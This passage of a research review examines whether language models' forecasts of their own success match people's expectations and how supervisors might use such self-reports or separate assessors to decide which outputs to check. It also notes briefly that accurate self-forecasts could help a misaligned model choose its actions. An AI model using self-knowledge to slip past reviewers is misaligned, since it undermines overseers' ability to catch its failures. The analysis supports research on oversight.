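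A correlation of 0.6 between a model's predictions of its own success and people's expectations could be poor or close to the best achievable, depending on how well groups of people agree with each other. If a second group of participants would match the first group's averages only moderately well, no model can be expected to match them much better.

Blandfort and Pawar deal with a similar problem by calculating a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measurements. They report each result as a share of this ceiling and leave out cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too constant to rank. Their ceiling accounts for noise in models' measured behaviour, but the joint test also needs a ceiling for noise in the averages of human expectation.

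Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment allows a rough estimate of the ceiling, the highest correlation a self-forecast could be expected to reach with people's average expectation. A problem's difficulty explained about 12% of the variation in what individuals expected of ChatGPT. If differences between questions account for only that share, and different people judge each question, the reliability of an average over *k* people is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.88/*k*). The ceiling is the square root of that reliability. It would be about 0.72 with eight people per question, the minimum for the test pairs in the Vafa survey, and about 0.93 with 50. A self-forecast that correlated at 0.6 with the average of eight people would be at 83% of the ceiling, which is close agreement.

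Researchers can also treat the model as one more participant. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a method for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. Using this test on the expectation forecast would show whether the model predicts what people expect as well as a typical person does. Using it on the self-forecast would show only whether the model's answers resemble people's, and passing would be a bad sign if people were wrong.

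### Controls

A second model should predict the first model's success from the same evidence, and the two should then swap roles, as in earlier comparisons between models.

Blandfort and Pawar's study shows how much such controls can change the interpretation of a result. In one of their nine tests, models predicted how well they would do in different academic subjects. Their predictions correlated with their results at 0.43 when they saw the exact questions, and the correlation was 0.40 when the prompt instead asked about "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.62, though averaging has an advantage because it removes noise. A joint test should include the same question about AI models in general, since asking it takes very little extra work.

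The second model could have different amounts of information. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet on whether other models would answer correctly and quickly learned that some, such as Gemma 2B, were weak on tasks like large prime numbers. The study had few hard questions, so it is only weak evidence that a model can learn another's particular weaknesses from its record. An "assessor", a predictor trained on one model's past results, would be a stronger outsider. Its training data should exclude whole subjects that appear in the test, as in the study by Yax and colleagues. Otherwise it could score well by memorizing which topics the model fails.

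Another control varies both whose answers the model reads and whose they are said to be. Researchers can show it an answer of its own or one from another model, and label either as its own or as the other model's, which gives four versions. If the forecast depends on the label but not on whose answer it is, the model is relying on a general idea of itself. If a model forecasts better from its own answers even when they carry another model's name, it may be using information in them that isn't in the label. Results so far give little reason to expect such an advantage. Across the behaviours that Blandfort and Pawar studied, models predicted themselves no better after reading their own record than after reading another model's. Given the same record of a model's behaviour, an outside model predicted that model better than the model predicted itself, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.19.

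The wording of a request can matter as much as the information in it. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of a situation and asked how often they would behave in a certain way, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. When the question was which of two situations would produce the behaviour more often, the correlation was 0.22. The joint test should therefore use several wordings, including a choice between two targets, and give people the same choice. Agreement that appears with only one wording is stronger evidence of the wording's effect than of what the model knows.

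When the model writes out its reasoning, researchers should keep that text too. Moran and Whiting found that, on three of six tests, a simple statistical model did better than language models' final yes-or-no replies. The statistical model used surface features of what the language models wrote while judging their confidence. A poor self-forecast may therefore leave out information that the model has already produced.

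A last control is to add a red herring, a detail that is irrelevant but tempting, to some of the targets. *Wrong and More Confident* also tested versions of its exam tasks with red herrings. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on average, and it fell most on tasks that the models had rated as easy. Adding red herrings would lower actual success while leaving the subject and most of the wording the same, so forecasts based on the subject would hardly change. This control would show whether people's expectations fall more or less than the self-forecasts.

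### What the results would mean

The strongest evidence that self-forecasts carry useful information would be a result like model B's on questions whose difficulty differs between people and models. The self-forecasts would be closer to actual success than people's expectations were, and the weight on actual success would be well above zero. Such forecasts could help a user even if a second model could have supplied them.

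To test whether the model has privileged knowledge of itself, researchers can compare its forecasts with that second model's by fitting *aᵢ* = constant + *s* × *qᵢ* + *t* × *mᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the second model's forecast and *mᵢ* is the self-forecast. If *t* is above zero, the self-forecast adds information to the second model's forecast. With privileged knowledge, *t* should stay above zero when the models swap roles and when a trained assessor replaces the second model. If *t* is close to zero each time, and asking about AI models in general works as well as asking about "you", the sceptical view is right about these models. Model B's forecasts would then be accurate because B understands language models, not because it understands itself.

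A result like model A's would support a stronger version of that view, in which models lack privileged knowledge and also make the same mistakes as people. The expectation forecasts would help to explain why A makes those mistakes. If A's self-forecasts were closer to its expectation forecasts than to its actual success, A might be basing them on its estimate of what people believe about AI systems. If its expectation forecasts were accurate and clearly different from its self-forecasts, the shared mistakes would have to have some other cause, such as relying on the same visible features of the questions.

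The test could measure how far people's expectations are from models' actual performance. No result can settle whether developers should build models that succeed where people expect them to, because that is partly a question of what to aim for. The case for building such models would be stronger if people's errors were large, grew as they saw more evidence and were greater for more capable models, and if self-forecasts failed to correct them. It would be weaker if people were mostly right, or if models like B were common.

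How many questions researchers need depends on which of these issues they want to settle. With 492 pairs, the size of the Vafa survey's test set, a correlation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is precise enough to tell a model like A from a model like B. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, models' predictions of their own success were better than another model's predictions by only about 0.01 in AUROC. Detecting a difference that small would take several thousand questions.

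## What users and supervisors gain or lose by relying on self-reports

Self-forecasts and the confidence a model states after answering are both *self-reports*. Even an accurate self-report is useful only if it changes what a person does and she has a better option than accepting the answer. Most experiments have tested reports that come with an answer, so they are indirect evidence about forecasts made beforehand.

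### What people read into an answer

Chatbots rarely say how sure they are unless asked, so users have to judge from the answer itself. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

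The participants never saw the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was measured as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, so the models' confidence contained information about their mistakes that readers did not get from the explanations. People also overestimated how often the models were right. They would probably overestimate less on ordinary questions, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

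In a second round, the team had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates rose with the confidence the model expressed and with the length of the explanation, but long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 with no explanation).

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than in the first round. People came closer to the models on both measures but generally remained less well calibrated than the models. This was a simulation, since no participant used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.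 People who did might come to trust the wording more, or stop noticing it.

People's own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and they were right about as often as the model (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2). When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them see which answers to doubt, but they often didn't know the right ones. Users who can look up the answer or ask an expert have more to gain from this wording.

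### When people have something to add

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a task in which people did have information of their own. Their 110 participants watched moving dots, picked the most common of four colours, saw an AI system's choice and its confidence, and could then change their minds. They learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could judge how reliable the system's confidence was. The researchers set the system's accuracy and the AUROC of its confidence separately for five groups.

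They also derived how well an ideal user would do. She follows the system only when its confidence implies a better chance of being right than her own. Her accuracy is

θ × *f* + *h* × *r*

where θ is the system's accuracy, *f* is the share of its right answers that she follows, *h* is her own accuracy and *r* is the share of all its answers that she rejects. Suppose she is right 55% of the time on her own, the system is right 66% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.89. If confidence scores follow bell curves on a log-odds scale, she follows 87% of its right answers and rejects 73% of its wrong ones, or 33% of all its answers. Her accuracy is then 0.66 × 0.87 + 0.55 × 0.33, or about 76%. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each system.

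| System's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People alone | People with the system | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did much better when the system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When that separation was nearly perfect, a system that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four more accurate systems did. As in Vafa and colleagues' example of a dominant model, greater accuracy didn't always make a system more useful.

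But the AUROC of language models' confidence is far below 0.99 on most tasks. When people were shown confidence with an AUROC of 0.76, close to that of the models in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, they scored only two points higher than people shown uninformative confidence. With about 22 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Whether people follow stated doubts

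People act on the uncertainty a model expresses, even when it is misplaced. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and GPT-4.1 picks one and places it on a board the person can't see. The participants took that person's role and said whether they would accept each placement or step in. Each participant saw one of five versions.

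| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| A description of the chosen piece as well | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubts added to wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubts added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

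In the third version, the researchers used the right answers to decide where to add doubts, which no real system could do, and put them on about half of the wrong placements. In the fourth, they added the same words whenever GPT-4.1 had spread its belief widely over the available pieces. Compared with the description alone, the doubts in the fourth version cut acceptance of right placements by 19 percentage points and of wrong ones by 7. Since 36% of the placements were right, people lost about seven right placements and avoided about four wrong ones for every 100 placements overall.

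The placements in the study were a harsh test of GPT-4.1's uncertainty. Its beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5 on them, no better than chance, compared with 0.65 on a larger set. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the model's uncertainty, and it often became confident in a lookalike.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. One group wasn't shown the model's uncertainty, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. None of the displays made people more accurate, and all four groups got between 62% and 66% right.

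Marking uncertain words raised people's agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. People who saw uncertainty displayed for each reasoning step checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Perhaps they felt that the display made their own checking unnecessary. If so, a self-report can do harm by leading people to skip a better source of information, even when they don't take it as a reason to agree.

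Self-reports can also change how sure people feel about their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt about 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI system's certainty was high. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, uncertainty about the whole answer or about each step made people less confident in their own answers but no more accurate.

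A model's expression of doubt can do less to discourage reliance in one language than in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people hard geography questions along with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". People then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, and they were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

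Japanese speakers generally hedge more, and GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese when asked to express its certainty. The extra hedging didn't make its answers safer to rely on, because readers discounted the hedges. Across the five languages studied, 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded most strongly were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a model's stated doubt about one task changes what people expect of it on another. It might, since people in the simulated tasks run by Biswas and colleagues carried their expectations from one task to the next. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the system, its actual accuracy on the previous task made no difference. A stated doubt that lowers someone's belief might therefore carry over just as a visible failure does. People could then rely too little on the model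 for a task it does well. The system in the simulation, for example, was right 30% of the time on grammar but 90% of the time on questions about images.

Research on general warnings provides only limited evidence. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of language models generally trusted them less, relative to web search, than people who saw only a standard disclaimer. This held across five kinds of health task, though the size of the difference varied. But the warnings were about language models in general, so people had good reason to apply them to every task.

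### The price of fewer errors

A model could decline to answer when its confidence is low, but it would then withhold some right answers too. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated this loss in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Their simulated model gets 75% of questions right and has well-calibrated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.71 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would withhold about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% only at 0.95 or above.

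These figures make sense if the error rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. The table shows what happens to 100 questions under that definition.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 or more | over 71 | under 4 | 5 | under 7% |

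A user of the first model would lose more than half of its right answers, and about one in eight of the answers she got would still be wrong. To get that error rate down to 5%, the model would have to withhold well over 90% of its right answers, given bell-shaped confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71.

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the simulated model is already well calibrated. A user who withholds tasks when the model gives itself a low chance of success faces the same tradeoff, since she also gives up tasks that the model would have completed.

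The team proposes that models express doubt instead of withholding answers. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a different one. A model can in principle report this correctly without knowing the correct answer. The user still gets the uncertain answers and can check the ones that matter to her.

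This would leave two problems. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would still sound confident, and the team accepts that only more knowledge can fix such mistakes. People may also reject right answers because the model sounds unsure, as many did in the puzzle experiment. Hedging would then lose some of the same right answers as withholding, though users could at least decide for themselves.

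### Deciding what to check

The supervisor of an AI system often has too many outputs to check them all, so she could use the model's predictions of its own success to choose which ones to check. Whether this works depends on how much the model's mistakes about its own success overlap with hers.

Suppose a model will fail 100 of 1,000 tasks. The supervisor doubts the model on 80 of those and trusts it on the other 20. The model's self-forecasts also flag 80 of the 100. She checks every task that she doubts or its forecasts flag. The table shows what happens to the 100 failures.

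| | Both doubt | Only she doubts | Only the model doubts | Neither doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Identical mistakes | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If her mistakes and the model's are unrelated, the self-forecasts catch 16 of the 20 failures she would have missed, leaving 4 undetected. If the model wrongly predicts success on exactly the tasks where she does, all 20 go undetected. Between these extremes, the number undetected is 4 + 16*c*, where *c* is the correlation between her misses and the model's, so a correlation of 0.5 would leave 12 undetected.

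She and the model agree on 68 of the failures in the first case and on all 100 in the second. If she took agreement as a sign of safety, she would feel safest in the second case, where the self-forecasts were no use to her. Agreement should reassure her only if she and the model are both accurate. If each missed only 2 of the 100 failures, at most 2 would go undetected, even if both missed the same ones.

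Nobody has measured this overlap directly. It is probably between the two cases in the table, because models' forecasts seem to depend mostly on features that people can also see but may interpret differently.

Self-forecasts would also flag many tasks that the model will complete. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting errors from 25 to 5 means catching 80% of them. The self-forecasts here catch the same share, but at an AUROC of 0.71 they would also flag about 52% of the 900 tasks that the model will complete. The supervisor would have to check roughly 550 tasks solely because they were flagged. At an AUROC of 0.85, she would have to check about 330.

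The example also assumes that she recognises a failure when she checks it. When the mistakes are unrelated, she checks 96 of the 100 failures. If she overlooks a quarter of those, another 24 get through, six times as many as the 4 she didn't check. Supervisors are more likely to be unable to judge the work as models take on harder tasks, and better self-forecasts can't make up for that.

Accurate self-forecasts could also help a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, to choose its actions.

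### Predictors that are separate from the model

A supervisor can instead use a third source of predictions, an assessor trained on the model's past results. *PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, tests pairs of models and assessors. The assessor must predict success without seeing the model's answer. The supervisor can therefore avoid running tasks that the model will predictably fail, and a persuasive answer cannot influence the assessor's prediction.

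The team scores each pair by the share of tasks a user can accept while keeping the model's accuracy on those tasks above a chosen level. By this measure, a model that is right half the time but fails predictably can score higher than one that is right two-thirds of the time but fails unpredictably. The team compares this to self-driving cars. A car that detects every pedestrian by day but often misses them at night may be safer than one that fails less often but in no pattern, because the first car's owner can avoid driving at night.

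The researchers trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models, using only the text of questions from a harder version of MMLU. In the first results, most assessors had AUROCs close to chance, and the best reached about 0.7.

At a required accuracy of 80%, the best pairs of model and assessor did well, partly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At 90% and above, the share of tasks on which a user could accept the model's answer fell sharply, and beyond 95% it was close to zero for every pair. The assessors did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which they had not been trained on. Supervisors would face the same problem whenever they gave a model a new kind of work.

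Stronger predictors, such as the large language models that Xiao and colleagues trained on each other's graded answers, can do better. Another option is to probe a model's internal activity, which *PredictaBoard* allows, although its first assessors did not do this.

An assessor can be useful even if it is less accurate than the model's self-forecasts. Suppose it flags half of failures, but its misses are unrelated to the supervisor's. It would then catch 10 of the 20 failures that she wrongly trusts. Self-forecasts that flag 80% of failures would catch none of those 20 if they missed the same ones she did.

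An assessor that reads only the question could make some of the same mistakes as a person. But it can learn from the model's record that the model fails at sums that look easy. Although it expects the benefits to be greater, *PredictaBoard* warns that people might rely too heavily on a model because it comes with an assessor, and that attackers could use an assessor to find inputs that make a model fail.

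### When people overrate a model and review less

So far we have treated the supervisor's effort as fixed, but people who think a model is reliable may spend less time on its work. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model to show that when this happens, a more capable AI system can lower the combined output of the person and the AI.

In their model, a worker sets up a project, which takes a fixed time *t*₀. The AI system attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* measures its capability. The worker then reviews the result for a time *t*. If it is wrong, she puts it right with probability 1 − e^(−*t*). The project therefore succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*x* − *t*). With *C* hours available, she completes *C*/(*t* + *t*₀) projects, so the expected number of successes is

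(1 − e^(−*x* − *t*)) × *C*/(*t* + *t*₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the review time that seems best given what she believes *x* to be. If she believes *x* is high enough, she doesn't review at all.

The table shows an invented case in which she has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and she believes *x* is twice its true value.

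| AI's true success rate | Success rate she believes in | Review per project (hours) | Projects attempted | Projects that succeed | Successes if she judged the AI correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 47 | 32 | 32 |
| 18% | 33% | 0.53 | 65 | 34 | 35 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 29 | 38 |
| 39% | 63% | 0 | 100 | 39 | 42 |

When the system's success rate rises from 18% to 29%, the worker's output falls from 34 successful projects to 29, fewer than she would complete without AI, because she has stopped reviewing its work even though it still fails most of the time. After that, she has no reviewing left to cut, so further improvements raise her output again. A worker who judged the system correctly would gain from every improvement.

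Underrating the system does much less damage. In the third row, a worker who believed *x* was half its true value would complete 37.6 successful projects, compared with 38.2 for one who judged it correctly. She would review more than she needs to, but the extra review would still catch errors.

This result is theoretical, and Qi and Wang did not test it on real workers. They cite a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Experienced software developers in the trial expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools and still believed afterwards that they had saved time. The trial shows that people can overrate AI even after using it, but it does not show that the developers lost time because they reviewed too little.

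Another assumption in the model is that the worker's chance of fixing an error doesn't depend on which projects the AI gets wrong. If the AI fails mainly on projects that she also finds hard, she will fix fewer errors than the table shows.

Among other remedies, Qi and Wang consider correcting workers' beliefs about what the AI can do. Self-reports could help, but most models in earlier experiments overstated their chances of success. A worker who believed their forecasts would review too little, even if the forecasts ranked her projects perfectly.

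A supervisor would do better to use the system's forecasts to rank projects by risk, and ignore how high or low the forecasts are overall. In the model, she spends the same time reviewing every project because she can't tell in advance which results are wrong. If the forecasts separated successes from failures, she could move review time from the safest projects to the riskiest, and base her total review time on how often the system has been right in the past.
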